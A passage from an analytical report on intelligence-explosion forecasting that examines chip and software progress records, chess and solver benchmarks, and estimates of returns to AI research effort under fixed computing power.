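Both calculations assume that a faster researcher shortens every part of the process, but somebody also has to build a factory and make the chips. Suppose this takes 12 of the original 18 months, and faster thinking shortens only the other six. The doublings then take 18, 15, 13.5, 12.75 months and so on, approaching 12 months but never falling below it. The first n doublings take more than 12n months, so the total time no longer converges. It doesn't converge with a much shorter delay either, though growth is then much faster.

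| Assumption | First four doublings, in months | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers, constant pace | 18, 18, 18, 18 | 15 years | 30 years |
| Researchers run on the chips | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.25 | 36 months | 36 months |
| The same, with β = 0.2 | 18, 10.3, 5.9, 3.4 | 42 months | 42 months |
| β = 0, with one month's fixed delay | 18, 9.5, 5.25, 3.1 | 44 months | 54 months |
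| β = 0, with twelve months' fixed delay | 18, 15, 13.5, 12.75 | 11 years | 21 years |

With an unavoidable delay of a year, giving the researchers unlimited speed saves only four years out of the first fifteen. With a delay of a month, computers become a million times as fast in four and a half years, compared with thirty at the human pace. In practice, the length of the delay matters more than whether the total time converges.

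### Ord's result on generation time

Ord proves a general version of this, in which generation time, the length of one round of the loop, can vary between rounds. Growth reaches a vertical asymptote, meaning capability becomes infinite at a finite date, only if the generation times add up to a finite total and capability grows without limit as the rounds continue.

The first condition requires generation time to approach zero quickly enough. Suppose the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. Ten rounds take 2.9 years, a thousand take 7.5 and a million take 14.4. The total rises very slowly but has no upper limit, so there is no asymptote. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is finite but about a hundred years, so convergence alone doesn't show whether an explosion would happen soon.

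How much each round adds has almost no effect on whether there is an asymptote. Ord compares two loops. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies capability A by 2^A, but the loop never reaches an asymptote. In the second, rounds shorten slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the loop reaches an asymptote even though the nth round adds only 1/n to A.

The roboticist Hans Moravec found a similar threshold when he improved on Solomonoff's series. He showed that the argument doesn't need Moore's law to be exponential. If the tenth generation of computers were a hundred times as fast as the first, and the twentieth four hundred times, the generation times would still shrink fast enough for the argument to work. They would shrink too slowly if the tenth were only ten times as fast as the first and the twentieth twenty times.

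A large class of growth is faster than exponential but has no asymptote, the date at which growth would become infinite. For example, if each round takes a year and squares the system's capability, a system that starts at 2 goes to 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and then about 4.3 billion. Its capability doubles once in the first year and 16 times in the fifth, when each doubling takes about three weeks on average. This is faster than any exponential, but capability is still finite at every date. The usual form of the research equation excludes such growth, because all its solutions that outpace an exponential become infinite. Ord thinks this intermediate kind of growth is more realistic for AI, if growth is faster than exponential at all.

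Ord points out that if an AI system's capability rose by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, a continuation of this pattern would have no asymptote. Some forecasters would nevertheless conclude from this early data that capability was following a hyperbola towards one. A falling doubling time does not show that there is an asymptote either, since in the squaring example doublings get shorter every year while the generation time stays the same. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

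He does not present this as reassurance. If automation made AI research ten times as fast and then never accelerated it again, people would still face a decade of progress every year. But his result means that we cannot infer infinite, or nearly infinite, capability from high returns alone, because even an r of 5 for chips cannot produce such capability while factories take time to build.

### Moore's law by the calendar

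The record can also be read to mean that progress would not accelerate even if AI did the research. Yudkowsky reports asking the inventor Ray Kurzweil about a graph of Moore's law. It showed when a $1,000 computer would match one human brain, a thousand and a billion, all on the same historical trend. Yudkowsky asked why the trend should stay the same once there were minds with a billion times as much computing power. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines were what would keep Moore's law going.

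On this view, the trend in calendar time is the basic fact, and researchers do whatever it takes to maintain it. The view has some merit. Moore's law has continued through many generations of hardware, and nobody has experience of superintelligence, so the trend rests on firmer evidence than a theory about what superintelligent researchers would do. Chips might also become harder to improve exactly as fast as the researchers become more capable.

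Yudkowsky answers that the doubling time must depend on the engineers, because nothing about chips depends on how often the Earth goes round the Sun. He asks readers to imagine researchers who think a million times as fast as people and so do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. If Moore's law held in calendar time, they would do 1.5 million years of thinking before producing the next generation of chips. He also thinks it would be a strange coincidence if chips suddenly became much harder to improve just when AI systems started working on them.

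The figures from Bloom and colleagues show how much research effort each stage of Moore's law required. They largely answer the objection, fair in 2013, that transistors can be counted but this "difficulty" has not been measured. In the research equation, a workforce that grows in proportion to A produces a constant doubling time only if β equals λ, so with λ = 1, Kurzweil's reading needs a β of 1. Had β been 1 since 1971, research effort growing at 6.8% a year would have made density grow at 6.8% a year, doubling about once a decade. Density actually doubled about five times as often. For Moore's law to keep a constant doubling time, β would have to jump from 0.2 to 1 when AI took over the research.

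Yudkowsky made the stronger claim that any regular curve of difficulty which prevented an explosion would also wrongly imply that human engineers could never have achieved exponential growth. That goes too far, because it leaves out the growth of the human workforce. A β of 1 is compatible with exponential growth if enough new researchers keep arriving. It conflicts with the record only because density grew so much faster than effort.

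The steadiness of Moore's law is weak evidence for either side. Yudkowsky suggests in a footnote that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to meet the industry's expectations. *Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics* likewise describes how the trend became a benchmark. If companies spent whatever was needed to stay on schedule, the straight line on the graph shows their target, and the rising cost shows how hard it was to meet. A self-imposed schedule could easily change if the companies had better researchers, which is one form of Lucas's warning about regularities.

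Kurzweil was answering on the spot, and Yudkowsky says it would be unfair to treat the reply as his settled opinion. Kurzweil argued in print in 2001 that long-run data on computing already showed faster-than-exponential growth. Ord recounts that Kurzweil favoured an equation in which the speed of progress is proportional to A log(A). The exponent itself grows exponentially under this equation, but there is no asymptote. Kurzweil preferred this because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

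### Factories and atoms

The estimate of r for chips counts research spending but not the cost of production plants. *Below the Surface* (2026), a paper on the resilience of science, notes that the cost of chip production has risen exponentially as components have shrunk. AIs could design chips for little more than the price of electricity, but someone would still have to pay for each new plant and install the machines. Yudkowsky counts spending on both plants and research in his comparison for Intel, and he says computing power still doubled faster than the investment did. He gives no figures for either, so it is unclear how far r would fall if plants were included.

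Chip progress also faces physical limits. Transistors are approaching the size at which electrons leak through barriers by quantum tunnelling and the spacing of atoms sets a minimum. *Below the Surface* points out that these limits and rising costs have slowed chip progress at the same time, and that their effects are hard to separate. If rising costs are the main cause, β may stay near its historical value and the gains from more research can continue to justify its cost. No amount of research can make a transistor smaller than its atoms, so β would rise without bound near a hard limit.

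Bloom and his colleagues assume a constant rate of progress and use data that end in 2014, so their results cannot show whether β has already started to rise. A limit on density could also stop the feedback loop very early. If density could increase only another eightfold, the researchers in Yudkowsky's thought experiment would reach the limit after three doublings, in 31.5 months.

Much better computers are physically possible, even beyond the limits of the transistor, but they might require something other than today's silicon chips. Yudkowsky calculates that 20 watts, about the power of a human brain, would be enough for 7 × 10^21 irreversible operations on single bits every second at room temperature. By his estimate, the brain uses about a million times the theoretical minimum energy for each operation. The historical record of r comes mostly from shrinking transistors, so it is little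 help in estimating how much research a replacement would take.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to reduce such delays even where it cannot remove them. If experiments and equipment were scarce, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on choosing the best experiments and analysing every result. If this cut the twelve-month delay in the earlier example to 2.4 months, computing power would approach steady exponential growth, doubling five times a year for a 32-fold annual increase. This is far slower than growth that becomes infinite after three years. But taking transistor density as the measure of computing power, each year would bring as much progress as Moore's law delivered in a decade, until the size of atoms prevented further gains.

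## Chess programs, solvers and other classical software

A feedback loop in software would not have to wait for factories, as one in chips would. The longest records of software progress come from classical programs, which mostly use methods that people worked out rather than ones a neural network learned from data. These include chess programs and solvers, which search for the answers to mathematical problems, such as the cheapest way to schedule a fleet of trucks.

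### Grace's six domains

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) collected such records to find out how fast algorithms improve and whether they improve smoothly. Where possible, she used tests that ran successive programs on the same computer. Elsewhere she estimated the contribution of faster hardware and attributed the rest of the improvement to software. She counted chess and Go as one domain.

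| Domain | Measure | Rate of progress | Share due to software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (SAT) | Time to solve problems that recurred in competitions | 19% less each year | Most, since hardware changed little |
| Chess | Rating of the best programs | About 50 points a year | About half |
| Go | Strength in handicap stones | About one stone a year | About half |
| Factoring | Digits in the largest number factored | 5.5 digits a year | Unclear |
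| Physics simulation | Effective computing speed | Exponential growth | About half |
| Operations research | Time to solve 1,852 mixed-integer problems | Speed doubled about every year | All, on fixed hardware |
| Machine learning | Percentage accuracy | Steeply diminishing gains | Not separated |

Solving a SAT problem means finding out whether any combination of "true" and "false" values can make a long logical formula true. Solving a mixed-integer problem means finding the best plan under many constraints when some quantities, such as the number of trucks, must be whole numbers. Grace concluded that software had contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware across the domains where she could compare them. AI Impacts, a research group, later noted that machine learning had sped up since her study.

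Most of her curves look fairly smooth over several years but contain large jumps. The handicap that the best Go program needed to beat strong young players fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and in three other years it did not fall. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes one release of a mixed-integer solver that was almost ten times as fast as the previous version. Its developers had worked through a backlog of existing theory, so much of the research behind that jump had been done earlier. Comparing each year's progress with that year's number of researchers would not account for this delay.

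The SAT competitions also show that solvers improved faster on harder problems. They sped up by 24% a year on problems that had taken the best solver more than 100 seconds, but by only 9% a year on those that had taken less than a second. Progress on any one problem therefore seems to slow once the problem becomes easy, even while solvers keep improving on harder ones.

### Old programs on new computers

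In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) separated the effects of hardware and software by running old and new solvers on both a PC from 1999 and a machine from 2019. They counted how many of 200 problems each solver finished, with a limit of 15 minutes per problem.

| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
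| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| Siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCal (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new one, so twenty years of software progress helped at least as much as twenty years of hardware progress. But the combined gain is larger than the sum of the two. Compared with the best old solver on the old computer, new software solves 33 more problems and new hardware 20 more, while both together solve 122 more, rather than 53. Grasp, an old solver, gained almost nothing from two decades of better hardware, while MapleSat was the weakest of the new solvers on the old computer but the best on the new one. As with brains and culture, the credit can't be divided between the two factors, because each makes the other more useful.

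Mixed-integer solvers have improved even more. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper, cites a 780,000-fold speedup from software between 1991 and 2015 and a roughly 570,000-fold one from hardware between 1993 and 2015. Together they make a problem about 450 billion times faster to solve. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) finds that these solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), the gains came from decades of small improvements to many parts of the solvers rather than from any single technique.

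Software and hardware have improved at oddly similar rates. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that programmers may always have plenty of decent ideas but lack the computing power to explore most of them. Faster computers would then let them find the good ones. If so, part of what looks like software progress depends on hardware, and AI researchers working on a fixed stock of chips would improve software more slowly than the historical record implies. As a test, the essay notes that chips have gained mostly in parallel computing since 2004, so algorithms that run in parallel should have kept improving at the same pace, while improvement should have slowed for those that must run step by step.

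### Algorithms that barely improved

Most of these examples come from fields famous for their progress. For a broader view, Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, went through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. They found 113 families of algorithms, each a set of methods for the same problem. They counted a new method as an improvement if it made the worst-case number of steps grow more slowly with the size of the problem.

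One family of algorithms finds the stretch of neighbouring numbers in a list that has the largest sum. For a list of n numbers, the simplest method takes about n³ steps and the best takes about n. The Computing Community Consortium (2024) explains that this is a trillion-fold improvement for a million numbers, compared with about 30,000-fold from hardware over thirty years. For ten numbers, the improvement is only a hundredfold. The rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the size of the problem.

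| Size of problem (n) | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Just under half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all, even on large problems. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because someone replaced an exponential-time algorithm with one whose number of steps grew far more slowly as problems got larger. Progress came in large, infrequent jumps, unlike the smooth improvement described by Moore's law.

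Algorithmic progress has also slowed. In the 1970s researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families known at the time, and the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that the remaining improvements may be harder to find, that researchers may have turned to approximate methods, or that some algorithms are already as good as mathematics allows.

These figures understate practical progress because they measure worst-case performance. A solver can become thousands of times faster on the problems companies care about, but if its worst case stays just as bad, Sherry and Thompson would record no improvement. Some of the algorithm families that seem stuck may have become much faster in everyday use.

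### What computing power buys in chess

Chess has the most detailed record. Programs and people are rated on the same Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, counting a draw as half a win. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, traced programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points, or about 73 points per doubling.

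A program needs much more computing power to look further ahead because it has to consider every reply to every move. If each player has ten choices per turn, the program must examine 10,000 positions to look four turns ahead and a million to look six turns ahead. A hundred times the computing power therefore lets it look only two turns further, unless it can skip bad moves.

Other estimates are similar. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, expected about 200 points from a tenfold increase in speed, or 60 per doubling. Grace reports that, according to chess forums, doubling processor speed adds 60 points and doubling the number of processors adds 40, which fits Yudkowsky's view that speed is worth more than parallel computing. The gains may shrink as programs get stronger. In experiments in the 1970s, a program called Belle gained about 200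 points for each extra level of search up to a rating of 2,000, and less after that.

Software has also contributed a great deal, though researchers disagree about how much. Thompson and colleagues find that computing power explains 88% of the variation in ratings. But programs that ran on faster computers usually came later and also had better algorithms, so a comparison with computing power alone probably attributes to hardware some of the improvement that came from software. Their paper also cites a study estimating that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a single 1994 PC, whereas Deep Blue needed a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second.

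Tests on fixed hardware show the contribution of software more directly. Grace found that the best programs gained 200 to 250 points on equal hardware between 2006 and 2013, roughly what a tenfold increase in computing power would have provided. Nearly all of this gain came in one jump in 2008, with a new version of the program Rybka, followed by about five years without clear progress.

Chess programming still had room for improvement despite that plateau. Stockfish, an open-source program, improved steadily from 2013 to 2024, with a jump in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. In July 2021 its rating was 3,547, which is 665 points above the highest any human has reached. A human with that record rating would be expected to score about 2% against it.

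### Estimates of r on both sides of 1

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) used the Stockfish record to estimate r, the returns to research effort. They measured the program's quality by its efficiency, meaning how much less computation a new version needs to play as well as an old one. They converted ratings into efficiency with a formula from Stockfish's developers, in which about 99 rating points equal one doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, a platform where developers try out changes by having versions of the program play each other.

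They found λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, which gives an r of about 0.83. If each doubling of efficiency also doubled the amount of testing, the extra tests would speed up progress by 31%, but further improvements would be harder to find, which would slow it by 28%. Together, these effects would lower the growth rate by about 6% per doubling, so the feedback loop would fade very slowly.

For other classical software, Erdil and colleagues had only an overall rate of improvement and a count of people who had published on the subject.

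| Software | Doubling time of efficiency | Estimate of r | 90% interval | Growth of efficiency divided by growth of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, 2013–2024 | 1.3–1.6 years | 0.83 | 0.6–1.1 | 2.4 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 | 4.2 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 | 1.5 |

The interval for Stockfish follows from its standard error of 0.15. Only the estimate for SAT solvers is clearly on one side of 1, and it has the weakest basis. Its two-year doubling time was inferred rather than measured. Erdil and colleagues based it on the finding by Fichte and colleagues that software had mattered at least as much as hardware, and on the usual two-year doubling time for Moore's law. Grace's competition results imply a doubling time of about 3.3 years. With that figure and the same growth in the number of researchers, the ratio in the last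 column would drop from 4.2 to about 2.5.

The choice of problem matters just as much. The growth figures imply that the number of researchers rose by about 8% a year for SAT solvers and 7% for linear programming, so nearly all of the difference between their ratios comes from how fast the software improved. Linear programming is mixed-integer programming without the requirement that some variables be whole numbers. If its solvers had matched the 13-month doubling time of mixed-integer solvers, its ratio would have been almost 9 instead of 1.5.

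The two figures for Stockfish show that the method of calculation also matters. The simple ratio of the two growth rates equals r only if efficiency and effort have both grown steadily for a long time. That was not true for Stockfish, so Erdil and colleagues fitted the research equation to the timing of the changes and got a value one third as large. The estimate of 5 for computer chips uses the simple ratio. This is safer for chips because their density grew steadily, but the chess result is a reason to treat the estimate with caution.

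Even the careful estimate depends on how many rating points a doubling of computing power is worth. At 99 points per doubling, r is 0.83. At the 73 points that Thompson and colleagues found, the same ratings would represent more doublings of efficiency, and r would be about 1.1. At 60 points it would be about 1.4. The developers' formula is probably the best one for Stockfish, but a plausible change to it would raise r above the threshold of 1.

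Counting tests is a better measure of effort than it may seem. Erdil and colleagues found that the number of tests had a statistically significant effect on Stockfish's progress (p = 0.004), but they found no significant effect of the usual measure of research effort on US productivity. Part of the Stockfish result might arise because developers run more tests when they have promising ideas. The number of tests also leaves out research done elsewhere, including the work on neural networks that made the 2020 jump possible.

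### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the whole record is evidence against an intelligence explosion. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear growth in performance. If intelligence behaves the same way, even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

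His main evidence comes from the five fields that Thompson and colleagues studied. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with

- 242 rating points in chess and 246 in Go,
- three-day weather forecasts that were a third of a degree more accurate,
- 6.7 points on a 100-point scale for predicting the shapes of proteins, and
- a rise of 43 percentage points in the share of BP's oil wells that succeeded, before allowing for the easier wells running out.

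Thorstad adds that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Anyone who thinks intelligence grows in proportion to hardware would have to conclude that computers became 33 million times more intelligent, which he finds implausible. He invites critics who dislike his measures to supply others that grow exponentially. If performance rose slowly because each improvement was harder than the last, he says, the problem remains but arises at a different point.

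The usual reply is that whether progress looks linear depends as much on the scale as on the progress itself. Ord gives the example of chess ratings, where an extra 242 points multiply the odds of winning by about four. A steady rise of 50 points a year therefore multiplies the odds by 1.33 each year and by almost 18 over a decade. On a scale with a ceiling, such as a score out of 100, results cannot grow exponentially for long, even if the underlying ability does.

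Grace had made the same point in 2013 and suggested measuring the output in the same units as the input to learn whether self-improvement would accelerate.

Efficiency measures how much computing power the old program would need to match the new one. Stockfish's efficiency improved by 55% a year, which meets Thorstad's request for a measure that grows exponentially. The research equation also uses efficiency. Ten times the computing power may add only 242 points to one chess program's rating, but it can run ten copies of the original program at once.

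Changing the scale does not fully answer his objection, though. A farmer cares about the forecast in degrees, and a third of a degree is no more useful when expressed in other units. If research problems are like this, so that each advance takes a fixed improvement in ability rather than more workers, then steady progress would require exponentially growing computing power. The objection is also strong against people who expect extraordinary powers from an AI system merely because it is "a thousand times more intelligent" on some undefined scale. It is much weaker against a forecast that relies on a growing number of equally able researchers.

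### Famous successes and narrow skills

Researchers often chose these domains because performance had improved. Grace warns that mixed-integer programming attracted attention after its large gains, and her figures for physics came from a report that argued for more large-scale simulation. One collection of SAT results, assembled to illustrate fast progress, includes a problem that took half an hour in 1994 and a ninth of a second in 1996. The competitions, whose organisers picked the problems without knowing how much solvers would improve, show much slower progress.

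*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports that in well-known cases, better algorithms often have the same effect as doubling computing power every one to two years. In Sherry and Thompson's broader sample, the median algorithm family has a doubling time of about five years on problems of a million items. In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US president reported that algorithms had improved far more than processors "in many areas", but Sherry and Thompson point out that the council based this claim on linear solvers alone. According to Grace, one type of linear solver had become 3,300 times faster by 2004 and then hardly improved until 2011.

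These samples therefore show how fast software can improve when things go well, and they probably overstate what is typical. A general AI system also depends on many processes. Thorstad notes that if only nine-tenths of a program's work can be sped up, the whole program can become at most ten times faster. The algorithm families that Sherry and Thompson found were not improving could impose such a limit, although programmers can sometimes avoid it by accepting an approximate answer.

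Automated tests can also quickly show whether a change to a chess program or solver helped. Stockfish's developers can run thousands of games to measure a gain of a few points, but no equally quick test shows whether a change has made a system better at economics or at choosing research questions. For this reason, Grace expects easily measured qualities to improve faster than others. The r of 0.83 for chess is already below the threshold, and it could still be too high for general ability.

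## Training efficiency in AI and the estimates of r

AI systems that took over AI research would work on training methods, data and code, much as people at AI companies do today. The record of their work is therefore the closest precedent for Good's loop, but it is short and incomplete. AI companies often keep secret how much computation went into a model, and most tests of ability become too easy within a few years. Estimates of r, the returns to research effort, fall on both sides of 1 for AI, and the answer to an unsettled question about computing power could lower all of them.

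### How fast AI software improves

Researchers usually measure progress by training efficiency, which compares how much computation old and new methods need to produce an equally capable model. Inference efficiency makes the same comparison for running a finished model. It is more directly relevant to the size of an AI workforce, but researchers have fewer years of data on it.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, so efficiency grew about 2.7-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was 4.5 to 14.3 months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has since compared this figure with later estimates by Aaron Scher, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and by another team that included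 Ho.

| Estimate | Growth in training efficiency per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), range recalculated with newer data | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher (2025) | 16-fold | 2 to 200 |

The estimates differ partly because researchers used different methods. One method is to pick a level of ability, find models that reached it at different dates, and fit a line through the amount of computation used to train each one. Usually only a few models qualify, so one unusual pair can distort the estimate. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and took roughly a fifth of the computation to train. A line fitted through those two models alone would imply that efficiency rises about 244 million-fold a year.

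The other approach fits an equation that links ability, computation and date. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at MIT, argued that this assumption could have made its estimate of the growth rate up to nine times too high.

Both approaches mostly describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. They largely miss post-training, when developers teach the model to follow instructions or reason at length, because companies publish little about how much computation this takes. Developers may also tune their models to do well on popular tests, which would exaggerate progress. The best guess in Epoch AI's comparison is that efficiency across all training improves tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor lies between 2 and 50.

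### Discovery, data and scale

New algorithms alone could hardly explain a tenfold gain in training efficiency every year. At that rate, DeepSeek's V3 would be about a million times as efficient as OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but the two models have broadly similar designs.

Better data may account for much of the difference. The researcher Beren Millidge points out that developers once trained models on largely unfiltered web pages, but now they select and clean the text or generate it with other models. They can also use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger BERT's ability with 3% of the training computation.

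The 3% figure excludes the computation used to train BERT. Distillation reproduces an existing ability with less computation, so it could increase the number of AI workers, but it does not by itself produce a model more able than the original. It also cannot fully explain the rapid gains in efficiency, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

The growth of training runs may account for much of the rest. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared small models that they trained with old and new designs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM in training runs of 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10^16. An improvement of this kind increases efficiency more in larger training runs.

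*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023, or about 2.2-fold a year. Improvements that help equally at every scale contributed a factor of only 2.6 over the whole period. Nearly all the rest came from the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

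If researchers had invented the transformer and then discovered nothing else, measured efficiency would still have risen until they had no more chips to add to training runs. Part of the progress that forecasters credit to research may therefore come from growth in computing power. But counting only the factor of 2.6 would be too pessimistic, because another invention as good as the transformer would bring its full benefit at today's scale immediately, without extra chips. Epoch AI suspects that such inventions are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found more of them.

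The experiments used at most 10^18 operations, but the conclusion is about models trained with 10^23, so it relies on extrapolating the trend by a factor of 100,000. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test better data or post-training. Models had recently improved even though training computation had grown little, and Epoch AI thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

### Two ways to estimate r

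In 2025, Whitfill and Anson Ho estimated r for AI with two measures of research effort. For the first, they counted the papers published each year on computer vision, on language processing, and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. They then fitted the research equation to these counts and to the measured growth of efficiency in each field. The central estimates of r ranged from about 1.2 to 1.9, but the whole 90% interval was above 1 only for language models.

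A count of papers is a crude measure because it misses engineers who train models without publishing and ideas from neighbouring fields. Language models, for example, depend on "residual connections", which came largely from work on computer vision.

Their second method used OpenAI's staff and its spending on computing power from 2022 to 2025. It assumes steady growth, so r is the simple ratio of growth rates, as in the estimate for chips:

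r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

The growth rates are natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors. Efficiency grew threefold a year (1.1), computing 3.7-fold (1.3) and staff 2.3-fold (0.85). The weight of 0.67 is the share of research spending that goes to computing. In a competitive market, a company should spend on each input in proportion to how strongly its output responds to that input, so the share can stand in for the strength of the response. Ho and Whitfill had to guess the share, but any value in their range of 0.59 to 0.75 gives an r between 0.93 and 0.99.

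The estimate of efficiency growth matters far more. The same calculation gives an r of 2.0 with the tenfold yearly growth that Epoch AI now favours, but 0.7 with the 2.2-fold growth that Gundlach and colleagues found. OpenAI has also drawn on research at universities, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly, so including them would lower the growth of research effort and raise r.

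### If the chips stay the same

Computing power and research staff grew together throughout the period behind these estimates. Software that improved itself without new chips would have only one of them to increase. Ho and Whitfill allowed for this by treating research effort as

(computing power)^0.67 × (researchers)^0.33

If AI systems double the number of researchers and computing power stays fixed, research effort rises by only about 26%. The effective r is then one third of the original, so every central estimate falls below 1.

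| Measure of research effort | r | 90% interval | r with fixed computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.42 |
| Papers on reinforcement learning | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 | 0.4–0.6 |
| Papers on language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.63 |
| Staff and computing at OpenAI | 0.96 | None given | 0.32 |

With this correction, acceleration would require an original r above 3, which only the very top of the interval for language models reaches. The correction assumes that researchers can substitute moderately well for computing power by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from each one. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, either input can largely make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress.

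In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They examined how much computing power each company bought per employee as wages rose relative to the price of computation. In their first model, the elasticity was 2.58, so researchers could easily replace computing power. In their second, the scarce input was the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

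If computing makes up two thirds of research costs and AI multiplies the number of researchers by a thousand, with no new chips, the three assumptions lead to very different results.

| Can researchers replace computing power? | Elasticity | Increase in research effort | When progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily | 2.58 | About 170-fold | r above 1 |
| Partly, as Ho and Whitfill assume | 1 | 10-fold | r above 3 |
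| Not at all | 0 | None | Only if improvements get easier to find |

The data are too weak to show which of these cases is correct. They consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always one third of what they used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also uncertain, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1, when they calculated the price of computation differently.

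In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson are more optimistic about working around a shortage of chips. They start with an earlier estimate of r for computer vision, 1.4. They argue that improvements outside pretraining could as much as double r, and that new abilities, which measures of efficiency miss, could double it again. Their best guess is that r is about 1 to 4. Accounting for fixed computing power lowers this to between 0.5 and 2, a milder correction than dividing by three. The possible doublings are judgements, and nobody has measured them.

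They give several reasons for the milder correction. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation, so small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. A large AI workforce could check each experiment for mistakes before running it, stop it as soon as the result was clear, and analyse it more thoroughly. It could also focus on work that needs little computation, such as better instructions for existing models.

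Eth and Davidson add that more efficient software lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu reply, in effect, that it also lets the company train a larger leading model, so the number of experiments at the leading scale stays the same. Which argument is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from experiments well below that scale. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many software changes look good in small models and fail in large ones.

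Forethought also acknowledges that discoveries may have been easier in the past because each increase in computing power let researchers explore a new range of model sizes. If so, researchers with a fixed stock of chips would run out of easy discoveries sooner, and the historical r would be too high even if small experiments worked perfectly.

### Tenfold faster in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues used these numbers to work out what would happen after full automation if r stayed at its historical value and nothing else limited progress. Averaging the paper-based results for the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. They assume that efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months. Each doubling then speeds up progress by 31%, so the next takes 76% as long. Nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so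 a year of today's progress would take about five weeks.

The high value of λ shortens the time the tenfold increase takes. At λ = 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would multiply the pace of progress by 2.6, although duplicated work ought to keep that multiple below two. Whitfill and Wu exclude values of λ above 1 from their models, and so does Tadepalli. With the same r, the tenfold increase would take about 23 months if λ were 1 and about 44 months if it were 0.5.

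Ho and Whitfill's correction for fixed computing power divides λ by three, which leaves it well below β. Progress would then slow instead, with the first four doublings taking 4.5, 6.6, 9.6 and 13.9 months.

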